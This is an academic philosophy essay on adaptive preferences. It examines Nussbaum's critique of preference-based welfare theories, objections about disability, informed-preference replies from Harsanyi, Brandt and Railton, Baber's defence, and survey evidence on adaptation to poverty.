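Nussbaum calls her main opponent "subjective welfarism", the view that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes and that social choices should add them up in some way. One of her arguments against it is that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. Another, close to Elster's charge of circularity, is that laws and institutions shape what people want. She also thinks liberty and bodily integrity are good in themselves, not merely because people want them, so it would be wrong to make a woman's claim to them depend on whether she currently wants them.

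Much of the case depends on this last argument, because the fact that a preference has adapted does not show that anything is wrong with it. Begon quotes Nussbaum's discussion of educational videos from the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian union, that encouraged women to see that they had more options. Nussbaum observes that nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. Viewers approve of the videos because they already think that self-respect and economic independence are important. Nussbaum therefore counts a woman's preference in social choice if she is used to having something on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, but not if she is equally used to going without it.

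Nussbaum is open about relying on a substantive view of what is good, but this limits what her argument can do against attitude-based theories. Anyone who accepts that liberty is good for people regardless of their wants has already rejected those theories, with or without adaptation. Anyone who does not accept it can agree that Jayamma adapted and ask why that made her worse off. (Nussbaum also argues that theorists such as Harsanyi and Richard Brandt, who correct preferences before counting them, rely on values that preferences did not supply.)

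Nussbaum puts "platonism" at the other extreme. This is the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good or just, because desires are so unreliable. She thinks platonists are right to scrutinise desires but cut political principles off too completely from people's experience. In her middle position, the case for the central capabilities rests mainly on an argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and desire has a supporting role. She thinks desires deserve some respect because they are an intelligent part of a person, and that a political system will not last long unless the people living under it come to want what it secures for them.

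Nussbaum adds that women who have learned to read, for example, do not usually want to go back to being illiterate. Their change in preference would count as learning under Elster's test of sending the farm labourer back to the farm. Their not wanting to go back is reasonable evidence that literacy is good for them, and an attitude-based theorist can welcome this evidence because it concerns what they prefer after trying both.

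Begon worries that the supporting role is circular. Nussbaum hopes that people with very different outlooks will agree on the list of capabilities. But if only reliable preferences count towards this agreement, and a preference is reliable only if it favours what is on the list, agreement is guaranteed. Nussbaum can avoid the circularity by justifying the list with the argument about dignity alone. The agreement would then add little support, and her position would be closer to platonism than she wants.

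### Paternalism

Nussbaum acknowledges that her list conflicts with many preferences that women seem to have about their own lives, and with men's preferences about women. A critic may ask what entitles a philosopher, or a government that follows her, to overrule these preferences. Her main reply, which she shares with Sen, is that the political goal is capability rather than functioning. A state should make sure that people can eat well, vote and work for fair pay, but leave them to decide whether to do so. Someone who fasts for religious reasons is as hungry as someone who is starving, but she has the option of eating, so the state has no reason to interfere.

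This is a good reply to the charge that the state would force women to live as Nussbaum thinks best. Under her proposal, the state would have given Vasanti legal protection and somewhere to go without forcing her to leave her husband, and it would have coerced only him. Nussbaum also points out that any bill of rights interferes in this sense with families and groups that treat some of their members badly. She allows more compulsion for children, such as requiring them to go to school, partly because adults cannot have some capabilities unless they functioned in certain ways as children.

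The reply is less complete when people must change their minds before they can use an opportunity. Jayamma could hardly take a better job if she thought such jobs were not for women. Begon uses Nussbaum's term "internal capability" for what people lack in such cases, and thinks that providing it may take deliberation and consciousness-raising as well as new options. The programme in Andhra Pradesh changed what the women wanted as well as the options they had. Whether this was objectionable depends a good deal on how it was done. Telling people truthfully that their water is making them ill respects their judgement, because it gives them a reason they can assess for themselves.

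The reply also doesn't settle which capabilities to guarantee. Guaranteeing an opportunity costs money that people might have preferred to spend on something else, so someone is overruling them even if nobody has to use it. Nussbaum herself says that the choice she values is a critical use of reason that many people do not practise. A woman who declines an option without reflection may therefore not have chosen in Nussbaum's sense, which makes it harder to argue that the state should simply respect her decision.

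### Disability and the charge of adaptation

A different objection is that privileged people can use the idea of adaptation to dismiss anyone whose contentment surprises them. Begon reports growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this so hard to believe that researchers have called it the "disability paradox". People can explain it away by saying that disabled people have merely adapted to a misfortune.

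The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this explanation in most cases. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, she defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", which does not by itself make a person's life better or worse, though it may in combination with other things. She argues that people who dismiss disabled people's testimony as adaptive preference commit a testimonial injustice, meaning roughly that they unfairly refuse to treat them as credible witnesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* entry, the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to practices such as denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants.

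Barnes thinks that Nussbaum's approach makes this mistake easy. If the central capabilities include bodily health and bodily integrity, and a disability is the lack of one of them, then a disabled life is worse than a similar life without the disability. A disabled woman who prefers her life as it is therefore prefers something worse. If she came to prefer it because she had no alternative, her preference counts as adaptive on Nussbaum's account. Nothing the woman says about how well her life is going could then count as evidence against the theory.

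The objection is strongest against people who assume someone has adapted without looking at her case. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preference, based on autonomy and on well-being, supports blanket claims that disabled people misjudge their own quality of life. But a person can be right that her life is going well and wrong about how it would have gone without her disability. Someone born deaf knows far more than a hearing person about being deaf, but less about what hearing is like. People who became disabled as adults have lived both ways, so their comparisons carry more weight, although they too may have adapted.

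Barnes doesn't want to give up the idea of adaptive preference altogether. As Begon describes it, Barnes's test is whether a preference clearly conflicts with the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. This test would probably count Vasanti's willingness to stay with her husband as adaptive, as it should. But it might well not count Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, because she showed no such distress. Begon similarly objects that women who have absorbed ordinary sexist norms may feel no conflict. She adds that things people are glad to have in their lives can also cause them stress and fear.

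Begon's solution is to separate two charges that critics make with the same words. A *well-being adaptive preference* is a poor guide to the person's own interests. Begon follows Colburn in tracing these preferences to covert influences. A *justice adaptive preference* is a poor guide to what society owes the person, and it may be perfectly rational. For example, a disabled student may decide against university because the available ones are inaccessible and treat disabled people badly. That could be a sensible decision, but it doesn't show that the student has no claim to a university education. The two kinds can overlap. Hidden influences might lead a deaf man to want neither music nor any part in politics. Begon thinks that both preferences may then misrepresent his interests, but that only the second is a matter of justice, provided he has other kinds of aesthetic experience open to him.

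Begon thinks the remedy should depend on what has gone wrong. The student already wants an accessible university, so the state should provide one and ask disabled people what it should be like. Another student might have come to believe that education is not for people like her, and she may need encouragement as well as a place.

This partly answers Barnes, because a government can decline to treat someone's contentment as proof of fair treatment without calling her irrational. Begon also recommends describing entitlements in fairly general terms. If people are entitled to mobility rather than to walking, a wheelchair user who does not want to walk is not rejecting any entitlement on the list, and nobody has to explain away her preference.

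But this separation is available only to people who deny that a person's interests settle what she is owed, and many welfarists accept that they do. It also gives up part of the case against attitude-based theories of benefit. Begon considers someone who has absorbed an oppressive view of herself so thoroughly that it fits everything else she believes and would survive her learning where it came from. Begon sees no reason to doubt this person's authority about her own well-being, given the preferences she now has, and objects only to using those preferences to decide what she is owed. If Jayamma was such a person, her employer still owed her equal pay, but we would need a further argument to show that her life was going worse for her than she believed.

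## The reply that only informed and autonomous preferences count

Many defenders of attitude-based theories agree with Sen and Nussbaum that Jayamma's acceptance of low pay does not settle what was good for her, but they deny that we must look beyond her attitudes to find out. In their view, a person's present wants can be mistaken, and she benefits from what she would want under better conditions, for example if she knew more or thought more clearly.

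Heathwood traces this idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought a desire theory more promising if it identified a person's good with what she would desire if she could foresee perfectly, in feeling as well as in thought, what getting it would be like. Heathwood's example is a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. If he knew, he would probably not want it. We can therefore say that the pie is bad for him without claiming that health is good for people regardless of what they want.

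Adaptation might work in the same way. If people who have come to accept deprivation would want more once they knew what they were missing, a preference theorist can say that they are badly off and explain why by referring only to their own preferences. The theorist thereby denies premise 3 of the argument from adaptive preferences, that the contented deprived person is well off on an attitude-based theory.

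### Correcting preferences with facts

Harsanyi defined the good of society in terms of people's preferences, but he thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. He therefore counted only a person's true preferences, and not the manifest preferences shown in their behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thinks that when we say someone wants what is bad for him, we can only mean that what he is now trying to get conflicts with his own preferences at some deeper level.

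By Harsanyi's standard, equal pay would probably have been good for Jayamma. She may not have known that women elsewhere did better-paid work, or that the kiln could afford to pay its women more. She was also supporting her children, so a higher wage would have served something she already wanted. The standard applies less clearly to the other things Nussbaum thinks she lacked, such as a sense of herself as someone with rights. Learning more about the kiln would not obviously have made her want to be treated as an equal. If she would not have wanted this even with all the facts, Harsanyi's view implies that her situation harmed her only financially.

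Harsanyi also needs to know how strongly people want things, and he suggests looking at the risks they take. If someone risks his life to escape a government that has shut him out of higher education, he evidently cares a lot about education. This can be misleading when people have little to fall back on. Suppose a worker can demand equal pay but may lose her job for it. We can put dismissal at 0 and equal pay at 1. If she would make the demand only with at least a 95% chance of success, her present job is worth 0.95 to her and equal pay adds just 0.05. A colleague with savings, who would make the same demand at even odds, values his present job at 0.5, so equal pay adds 0.5. She may want the raise as much as he does and simply be more afraid of dismissal. (The figures are invented, and Harsanyi himself warns that comparisons between people may rest on too little information.)

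The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a more detailed account of how facts might correct desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt was impressed by therapies that change what patients want partly by confronting them with facts and logic. He called a purified version of these therapies "cognitive psychotherapy". In it, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence the person through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced states such as relaxation, because these could bring in other people's values. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what is rationally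 desired.

Brandt expected the treatment to remove four kinds of mistake:

- desires that depend on false beliefs
- desires and aversions that a person picked up from parents or others, and could not have acquired from experience of the thing itself
- generalisations from untypical examples, such as an aversion to all dogs after one bite
- exaggerated desires that come from early deprivation, such as a craving for money in someone who grew up poor.

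The last of these is close to the opposite of adaptation, since Brandt worried that deprivation makes people want too much. The second fits Jayamma better. If she took no interest in the better jobs because everyone around her treated them as men's work, thinking vividly and repeatedly about what those jobs are like might have given her an interest in them.

But Brandt accepted, as a possibly surprising implication of his definitions, that some desires resist all such treatment because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these desires count as rational. If Jayamma learned as a small girl that women come second, and no amount of reflection on the facts would have changed this, Brandt has to say that her acceptance of less was rational. This is awkward for a reply to Sen and Nussbaum, because it makes the most thorough adaptation the hardest to criticise.

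Sennett objects that the same is true of an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends and still wants to drink. He suggests that desires that the treatment does not affect might be neither rational nor irrational. Brandt would then not have to approve of Jayamma's acceptance, but his theory would give him no way to judge it.

It is also unclear whether Brandt's treatment is a kind of reasoning. A smoker who pictures a diseased lung every morning may lose the desire to smoke because the image disgusts him, whether or not he has thought about his reasons for stopping. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper quotes Brandt's explanation that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually weaken it. Piper argues in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that this account confuses conditioning with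 deliberation, and at best distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Railton's version treats a person's informed self as an adviser to their actual self. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse, while water or clear soda would help. If Lonnie knew this, he would want his actual, uninformed self to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, this is what it is for clear fluids to be good for Lonnie.

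It matters that the informed Lonnie is choosing for the actual Lonnie rather than for himself. Heathwood illustrates this with an example from James Griffin, who might love caviar if he were fully informed about food, but would get nothing from it now because he hasn't acquired the taste. If we asked what the informed Griffin would want for himself, we would have to say that giving the actual Griffin caviar today would benefit him. An informed Griffin who was choosing for the actual one might choose something else.

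Jayamma's adviser would know what decades of carrying bricks do to the back, what women earn elsewhere, and how the kiln's owner would respond to a protest. She would presumably want Jayamma to have more money and lighter work. But Railton also asks what the adviser would want Jayamma to *want*. If the owner was never going to pay women more, the adviser might well prefer that Jayamma not spend years longing for higher pay. Railton can therefore say that equal pay would have been good for her and that, since she couldn't get it, being content without it was good for her too. This verdict is more plausible than approving of her contentment or treating it as a defect, and it does not require any good independent of attitudes.

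The verdict depends on what the adviser cares about. She is Jayamma with more information, so her basic aims are Jayamma's, or develop out of them. Railton thinks our clearest notion of a reason to act is instrumental, meaning that people have reason to do what advances their ends. Suppose one of Jayamma's most basic aims was to be a good woman as her neighbours understood it, and this included accepting less than men received. The adviser could share that aim without any error of fact or reasoning.

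The adviser also has to wish her well. Heathwood points out that a fully informed person might find her actual self's ignorance pathetic and feel only disdain for her. One could stipulate that the adviser's "sole aim is to advance the well-being of the advisee", a phrase Heathwood takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Heathwood thinks this is circular, because what is good for a person would then be whatever someone who wants what is good for her wants her to get.

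### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner defends an attitude-based theory that is not about preferences. He thinks a person's welfare consists in being happy, which for him is largely a matter of being satisfied with how her life is going. But her satisfaction has to be authentic, meaning informed and autonomous.

Sumner's information requirement is weaker than Harsanyi's or Railton's, because a fact that someone doesn't know matters only if learning it would change how she feels about her life. For example, if a woman is satisfied with her marriage but doesn't know that her husband is unfaithful, her satisfaction is a poor guide to her welfare if finding out would make her miserable, but not if she wouldn't mind. The autonomy requirement is meant for cases like Sen's. Satisfaction can't be taken at face value if it comes from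 indoctrination, or from an upbringing that trained the person for a role and left her unable to question it.

Sumner can discount the deeply learned attitudes that Brandt has to accept. If Jayamma's upbringing left her unable to question her place, her lack of complaint does not prove that she was doing well, even if no fact would have changed her mind. However, setting her satisfaction aside does not tell us how well her life was going. We might ask how satisfied she would have been with the same life if she had grown up free to question it. But a woman with that upbringing would have differed from Jayamma in much more than her opinion about wages, and it is not obvious why that woman's feelings should determine how well Jayamma's life was going.

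Sumner also has to say which kinds of upbringing undermine autonomy, because all children learn roles from adults. A girl whose parents raised her to be ambitious did not choose her ambition either.

### Nussbaum's charge of hidden values

Nussbaum thinks that theorists can settle such questions only by building values like equality and independence into their correction procedures, and that these values are why the procedures give the right verdicts about women like Jayamma.

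Suppose we try to describe good conditions for a young woman to work out what she wants. We might say that nobody should intimidate her, that she should not have to defer to her husband's family, and that she should be able to discuss things with others as an equal. A village elder might deny that these are neutral conditions for thinking clearly, because he believes that young women judge best under the guidance of their seniors. She may well come to approve of deference if she forms her preferences under his conditions, and she may come to approve of independence if she forms them under ours. We can't defend our conditions by pointing to the preferences they produce, because he can do the same for his.

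The educational videos from the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA) raise the same problem about influence, since the people who approve of them would not approve of videos that taught women to hide at home. To see whether a purely formal test could explain this, imagine that two film-makers use exactly the same techniques, one to teach confidence and the other to teach submission. A formal test looks at how an influence works and ignores what it teaches, and several candidates seem to fail:

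- *Openness.* The women at both screenings know that the film is trying to persuade them.
- *Vividness and repetition.* Brandt's treatment relies on both, and the two films have them equally.
- *Truth.* The film about staying at home need not contain anything false. It could consist of accurate reports of attacks on women who were out alone.
- *Stability.* A girl who learns either lesson early enough may hold on to it through any amount of later reflection.
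- *The number of options.* Women who see the film about confidence will consider doing more things. This is a real difference, but to treat it as decisive we must already think that women are better off for having and considering more options, which the other film-maker denies.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks that vividness or stability is enough. A preference theorist who appeals to truth has a better answer, because a film can be accurate but incomplete. The film about submission leaves out the women who go to work every day and come home safely with their wages. We could show both films to the same women, tell them everything else that is relevant, and see what they prefer. If nearly all of them wanted to go out, we could distinguish the films without assuming that going out is good for women. Wanting the whole truth is a standard for forming beliefs, and the elder presumably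 accepts it in other decisions, such as buying a cow.

Nussbaum could reply by asking us to imagine the opposite result, in which six women in ten preferred to stay hidden after seeing both films and learning all the facts. Most people who admire the SEWA videos would not conclude that those six were better off at home. This suggests that their admiration was not based on what informed women would prefer. It does not show that the admirers are right, and a committed preference theorist might say that they should change their minds.

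Heathwood reports a similar suspicion about desires that look worthless rather than adapted. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose only aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Some theorists hope that nobody with full information would want this. Heathwood finds it hard to see why information must always remove such a desire. The suspicion is that these theorists unconsciously treat losing desires for things it isn't good to get as part of becoming informed. If so, they are relying on goods that do not depend on desire, and so have abandoned the theory.

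Harsanyi states one of the values openly. He excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the preferences that society should count, even when they are a person's true preferences, because he thinks goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help him hurt another. This is a view about what we owe each other, and it does not change his account of what benefits an individual. But a government would have trouble applying it to people who were ceasing to adapt. If Jayamma had come to resent the men's higher wages, officials would have had to decide whether to exclude her resentment or treat it as a reasonable complaint, and it is difficult to see how they could do so without a view about what she deserved.

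### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raise a different objection to theories like Railton's. They doubt that a fully informed self could determine what is good for a person, even if it were described without assuming any values.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that no single vantage point allows the adviser to compare lives in the way the theory needs. To compare all the lives open to a person, she must know what each is like from the inside, which she cannot learn just by reading about them. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never experienced anything outside the community. An adviser who remembers living in many other ways cannot find out what this life is like for someone without those memories. She might instead live each life in turn, forgetting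 the earlier ones each time, and get all her memories back at the end. But getting them back would be an enormous shock, and it is unclear why her judgement just afterwards should be reliable.

His argument matters for Jayamma because her experience was so limited. An adviser who had also lived as a prosperous lawyer might find the kiln unbearable partly because of the contrast, which Jayamma never felt. But if the adviser had not lived any such life, she wouldn't be fully informed.

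Rosati asks why a person should accept the adviser's authority. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she points out that what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. A timid person may be unable to appreciate what is good about an adventurous life unless she becomes less timid. By the time she has fully appreciated every life she could lead, she may have changed so much that her earlier self would not recognise her judgements as authoritative. The philosopher Don Loeb makes much the same objection.

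Rosati's objection is especially serious for someone who chose an attitude-based theory to respect each person's own outlook. Such a theorist faults objective theories for counting things as good for people who could never care about them. If the informed Jayamma is a stranger to the actual one, a theorist who follows the informed Jayamma's wishes is still judging what is good for the actual Jayamma by someone else's values, as a philosopher with an objective theory does.

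An adviser theory can meet part of this objection, because the adviser chooses for the actual person and doesn't have to share her tastes. Sobel himself accepts that such a theory avoids the mistake of treating the adviser's interests and the actual person's as the same. But the theory still needs an adviser whose wishes the actual person has some reason to heed.

### Requiring less information

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends "informed" theories, which require only preferences that a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement about her options. He rejects "ideal" theories, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, as extreme and untenable. On the informed version, a person can be more or less well informed, and how much she needs to know may depend on the choice she faces.

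This greatly weakens Sobel's and Rosati's objections. To decide whether she would like to train as a bricklayer, Jayamma would need to know what bricklayers do, what they earn and whether anyone would hire her, not what every possible life is like. She would still be recognisably herself after learning this.

It is less clear how well Fumagalli's conditions address adaptation. Besides information, he requires a degree of consistency, such as transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. People who violate this can lose money through a series of trades that each seem attractive to them. Fumagalli also cites experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed the problem. A preference theorist can reasonably appeal to this kind of correction because people accept the standard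 themselves. But someone who has adapted may have consistent preferences. A woman might prefer low pay and a quiet life to equal pay and a quarrel, and prefer either to losing her job. Her ranking has no inconsistency to correct, and adaptation often makes preferences more consistent by removing the ones that conflict with a person's circumstances.

Methods that rely on actual choices have the further difficulty that a person may never have been offered one of the options being compared. Fumagalli discusses a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, on which one option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when the first is available. Nobody offered Jayamma equal pay, so her choices at the kiln provide no comparison between equal and unequal pay. Fumagalli also allows economists to use hypothetical choices, but Jayamma's answer to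 a hypothetical question might be adapted too.

Fumagalli grants that working out people's informed preferences typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare. He replies that this is no special fault of the theory, because the concept of welfare is itself partly evaluative, so anyone who judges how well off a person is will usually rely on such assumptions. This is a fair answer to a critic who claims to avoid them, but Nussbaum says openly that her list rests on a view about what is good. She objects that the preference theorist also relies on such a view and describes the result as the person's own preference.

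Fumagalli's defence also doesn't suit every attitude-based theorist. He considers the objection that the right way to weigh the costs and benefits of a choice is unavoidably subjective. He replies that this seems to presuppose a "radical subjectivist" view, on which people's well-being depends exclusively on their own attitudes to their lives, and that such a view faces serious objections. But Sen and Nussbaum are attacking roughly this view, so those who hold it will need another answer to them.

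### Whether the correction needs a theory of the good

Heathwood handles the cherry pie case without correcting the man's desires. He says that eating the pie is good in itself for the man who wants it, but bad for him overall, because it will make him ill and so frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire to go for a hike. The same approach works for Jayamma to the extent that low pay frustrated her other desires. It does not work for someone whose deprivation no longer frustrates any desire, and the critics' objection depends on that case.

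Defenders of the correction have a good argument that facts, at least, are neutral. When people want something, they want it as they believe it to be. If a woman orders soup thinking it is tomato, and it is actually beetroot, she doesn't get what she wanted. We can tell her what is in the soup and ask again without any theory about which soups are good. Giving people facts in this way helps us find out what they favour, and Nussbaum's charge has little force against it.

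The argument is harder to extend to autonomy. We can tell a woman that she accepts low pay because of the way her parents raised her, which gives her one more fact to consider. If she then changes her mind, the preference theorist has the verdict he wanted. But if she thinks it over and still does not mind, he can set her preference aside only by claiming that her upbringing disqualifies it. He must then explain why an ambitious girl's upbringing does not disqualify her preferences too. He cannot appeal to false beliefs if the woman no longer has any. Appealing to her ability to question her role is more promising, but he has to say how much questioning is enough without using her continued acceptance of low pay as evidence that she has done too little.

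Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can give such an explanation without a theory of the good. A preference theorist who thinks it impossible can keep correcting preferences for ignorance of the facts but stop correcting them for the effects of upbringing. He would then say that a woman who knew everything relevant and still did not mind earning less than men was no worse off for lacking equality itself. She might still be worse off for lacking the money, and her employer might still be treating her unjustly. Nussbaum would say that she was missing something good whether she minded or not.

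## The reply that deprived people do not prefer their deprivation

H. E. Baber doubts that many deprived women prefer their deprivation. In a reply first made in 2007 and developed in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), Baber argues that the women in Nussbaum's cases put up with poor conditions but would choose better ones if these were available and they knew it. If so, a preference satisfaction theory already implies that they are badly off, because they are not getting what they prefer. Baber accepts that some people do come to like poor conditions, but argues that they are usually better off getting what they like than being denied it.

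Baber's claim about Nussbaum's cases contradicts premise 2 of the argument from adaptive preferences, that the deprived person now has most or all of what she wants. Whether Baber is right depends partly on what it means to prefer something and partly on how people respond to hardship, which psychologists and economists have studied.

### Choosing an option and preferring it to all others

Preferring something, unlike wanting it, requires an alternative. For Baber, to prefer x to y is to be disposed to choose x over y after proper deliberation and with the relevant information. A person can have this disposition without feeling anything or knowing that she has it. In Baber's example, a student signs up for Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit. She still prefers Sanskrit to Spanish if she would have chosen it had she known about it.

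Baber attributes the following rankings to Jayamma, who carried bricks for less than the men earned, and to Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband.

| Rank | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better job, and no frustration | A home, and no beatings |
| 2 | Her present job, and no frustration | A home, and occasional beatings |
| 3 | Her present job, and frustration | No home, and no beatings |

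Each woman settled for the option in the middle row. This shows that she ranked it above the bottom row, but not how she ranked it against the top row, which she believed she could not have. Vasanti was wrong about this. Her family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left her husband once she knew they would. Jayamma was probably right. She had seen what happened to other women in her position and reasonably expected the same for herself.

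Jayamma's column also shows why accepting her job could be good for her, though not as good as getting a better one. She moved from the bottom row to the middle one by not dwelling on her wages. Baber calls this life-adjustment, and contrasts it with life-improvement, which would have moved her to the top row. Baber compares life-adjustment to a dieter losing her craving for cheese. The dieter is better off than when the craving was strong, but she would still eat cheese if it weren't fattening, and she would be better off again if there were a low-calorie Stilton that tasted like the real thing.

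The woman in the earlier example has ten equal desires, five of them frustrated, and her score rises from 0 to 5 when she gives up those five. Baber would say she has probably given up only the longing and still has the preferences. If so, the five frustrated preferences still count against her, and her score is still 0, apart from whatever she gains by not feeling frustrated.

Baber presents this as an advantage of preferences over desires, because Nussbaum's criticisms seem to assume that a desire is something felt, like a craving. But many desire theorists also think that a person can desire something without feeling anything, and they could use Baber's reply unchanged.

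The reply has a limitation that Baber partly acknowledges. Nearly everyone would prefer something they can't get. A well-paid surgeon would gladly take the same salary for half the hours, but we don't usually think this makes her badly off. Baber accepts that preference rankings have no natural top or bottom, and concludes that a preference theory tells us only which of two situations is better for a person. We can therefore say that Jayamma would have been better off with a better job. But we can't say that she was badly off and the surgeon is not without also knowing how much each stood to gain, which a ranking does not show.

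### People who really have acquired the taste

Baber's example of a real change of preference is the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm that gave Stockholm syndrome its name. The hostages became attached to their captors, rejected help from officials, and defended the robbers after their release. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister from the vault and begged him to let her leave with the kidnappers. She later said that in such a situation your values and morals change in some way. Unlike the fox, who goes for the grapes as soon as he can reach them, the hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance.

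Even this case is not clear-cut. A hostage may have good reason to fear a police assault more than a drive with the robbers, so Ehnmark's request could have been a choice of the least bad option, as Baber says of Vasanti. The hostages stayed friendly to the robbers after the danger was over, which is better evidence that something in them had changed.

Suppose a man has spent thirty years in a cold room because he couldn't afford to heat it, and has come to like the cold. When his landlord offers him a warm room at the same rent, he understands the offer and turns it down. Baber's view implies that moving him anyway would make him worse off, and this seems right. Sen and Nussbaum could mostly agree, since they want people to have the opportunity to live in a warm room without being forced to.

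But they can still ask whether he is as well off as he would have been if he had always had heating and never acquired the taste. He ranks the cold room first, but he would otherwise have ranked the warm room first. Baber compares options by a single ranking, so her account doesn't determine which of these two lives is better. Elster found the same gap in ordinal utilitarianism. Baber's point about acquired tastes is therefore good advice on how to treat people whose preferences have changed, but such people remain possible counterexamples to the preference satisfaction theory.

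Baber's defence of the theory therefore relies on such cases being rare. This defence helps a government that wants to use preferences to guide policy. It is less useful against a philosophical argument that needs only one case, although critics must still find a better one than Jayamma. They need someone who would turn down the better option with full knowledge of it, and whose loss is serious enough that we are confident she is worse off. The man in the cold room meets only the first condition.

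### What Nussbaum's cases and the surveys can show

Baber's main evidence is that the women Nussbaum describes took better options once convinced that these were available. The women of Andhra Pradesh, for example, began to demand clean water after a government programme. Baber thinks it very unlikely that they would previously have said they liked dirty water, and suggests that the programme informed them without changing their preferences. They had assumed that things would never change because they never had.

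The reply is more plausible for clean water than for a sense of having rights. Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thoughts "highly speculative" and objects that Nussbaum did not discuss ideas of rights or personhood with Jayamma. But the preference ranking Baber attributes to Jayamma is also an inference.

Surveys about domestic violence raise a similar difficulty. Baber cites reports that in 19 countries a third or more of women agreed that it can be acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. Baber thinks many of them were describing local rules rather than expressing a preference, since they were asked whether a husband is "justified" in certain situations. In Nigeria, the proportion of women who accepted beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors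 of rejecting it. Baber thinks educated women can distinguish what their community permits from what is right because they know about other ways of living. But education might also have changed what they valued. The figures fit both explanations, because the women were asked whether beating was justified, not what they would have chosen.

### Four changes that can look the same

Researchers often use "adaptation" for any return towards a person's earlier level of reported well-being. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that the word covers many processes. A person may stop feeling something, keep feeling it without noticing, notice it without judging that it matters, judge that it matters without saying so, or have learned that it is polite to sound grateful.

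Four of these possibilities are particularly easy to confuse. Suppose a man can afford only a flat beside a railway, and after five years he tells an interviewer that he is satisfied with it.

- **Fading emotion.** The trains used to make him angry, and now they don't.
- **A shifted reporting scale.** He is as irritated as ever, but now calls an evening "good" if there were fewer trains than usual.
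- **Lowered aspiration.** He has stopped looking for a quieter flat because he doesn't expect to find one.
- **A changed preference.** He would turn down an otherwise identical quiet flat at the same rent.

Only a change in what the man prefers contradicts Baber. Fading emotion makes him happier, while a shifted scale changes only how he rates his happiness. Lowered aspiration is closest to what Sen describes in poor people, but a person who has stopped pursuing something can still accept it at once if somebody offers it.

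Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* describes a review of 235 studies of people who met obstacles to their goals. The review concluded that adjusting a goal is often more beneficial than persisting with it. This supports Baber's view that life-adjustment can do people good, but it does not show that people who adjust no longer prefer what they gave up.

### Satisfaction during poverty and after disability

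If people commonly became content with deprivation, we would expect those who become poor to report low satisfaction at first and then recover. Psychologists have found some support for a general pattern like this, called the hedonic treadmill, in which people react strongly to a change in their circumstances and then gradually return to a level of satisfaction that depends on their temperament. But in 1999 Frederick and Loewenstein hypothesised that people do not adapt in this way to losing the basic necessities of survival and reproduction (reported in World Economic Forum 2015).

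The best evidence on poverty comes from a long-running German survey. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) used the survey's data on almost 54,000 people from 1985 to 2012. Each year, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The paper counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. It compared each person's ratings while poor with their ratings at other times, so the results don't depend on whether poor people are more or less cheerful by nature.

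They estimated the loss of satisfaction from poverty as

0.138 + 0.429*d*,

where *d* is the gap between the person's income and the poverty line, as a fraction of the line. For someone just below the line, *d* is close to 0 and the loss is about 0.14 points. For someone with half that income, *d* is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.35 points, roughly as much as people lose when they separate from a partner.

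To test for adaptation, the economists looked at 8,115 cases in which a person entered poverty for the first time in the survey. The loss was about 0.2 to 0.3 points in the first year and stayed roughly there for as long as the person remained poor. Increasing hardship did not explain the lack of recovery, because the pattern was the same after the economists allowed for how poor people were each year. Women who had been poor for five years or more reported a partial recovery, but it came from those who were 60 or older when they became poor, some of whom may have been recovering from the death of a husband. Fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,600 spells of poverty among women lasted that long, so the evidence about very long poverty is limited despite the size of the survey.

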